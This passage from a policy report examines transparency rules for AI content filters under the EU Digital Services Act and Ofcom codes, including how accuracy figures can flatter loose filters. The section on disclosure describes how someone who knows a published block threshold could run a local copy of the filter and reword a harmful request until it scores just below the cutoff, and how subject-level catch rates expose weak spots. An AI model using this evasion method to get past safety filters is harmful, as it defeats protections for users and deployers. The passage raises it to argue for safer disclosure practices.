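Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, comes closest to a duty to publish real strictness. It requires online services to report on their moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means". Small companies are generally exempt. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break these figures down by official EU language.

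The wording leaves companies a lot of room, because the Act doesn't define accuracy. The usual measure, the share of all decisions that are correct, rewards loose filters when harmful messages are rare. These are the figures for the two-curve model with 1 percent of requests harmful:

| Filter blocks | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low and above | 93% | 69.4% |
| Medium and above | 69% | 93.1% |
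| High only | 31% | 98.7% |
| Nothing | 0% | 99.0% |

A company could switch its filter off and truthfully report its highest accuracy yet. Requiring companies to report recall and the false-positive rate separately would prevent this, especially if an outside body supplied the test messages.

Article 15 also fits AI filters badly, because the Act defines moderation as dealing with content that users provide, and a chatbot's replies come from the model. Companies that sell filters may fall outside the Act too. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Article 40, which gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms, didn't cover Perspective, even though its developer, Jigsaw, belongs to Google's parent company.

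Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, comes closer to regulating the cutoff itself. Its codes on illegal content, in force since March 2025, recommend that certain services scan for known images of child sexual abuse and configure the matching technology to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall. They should consider the risk of such images on their platform and how many of the matches are false. This is sensible because it ties the cutoff to the harm instead of imposing one number on everyone. But the recommendation covers matching against known images, not graded filters for AI models, and it doesn't make companies publish the balance they chose.

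Neither the EU's rules nor Ofcom's codes require an AI deployer to publish its filter's cutoff, and there appears to be no such rule elsewhere.

### Would disclosure help people evade the filter?

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that companies may withhold their methods to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping people evade moderation. Evasion is the greatest concern when anyone can download the filter. Someone who knew that a product blocked requests at 0.68 could run their own copy of the filter and reword a request until it scored 0.67, without sending the product any suspicious messages. If they didn't know the cutoff, they would have to experiment on the live product, where the deployer might notice.

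A deployer can publish its filter's error rates without the cutoff. For example, it could state that the filter blocks 69 percent of harmful test messages and 6.7 percent of harmless ones. Customers would then know how strict the product is, but attackers wouldn't learn which score to stay under. The error rates are also more informative than the cutoff, whose meaning depends on the filter.

Error rates that are too detailed can also help attackers. A report that the filter catches 95 percent of requests about explosives but only 20 percent about poisons would show them which subject to try. The deployer could publish results by severity tier and give the breakdown by subject only to a regulator or an auditor. Jigsaw set a useful precedent with Perspective by publishing performance figures and advice on choosing cutoffs while people were using the service to moderate comments.
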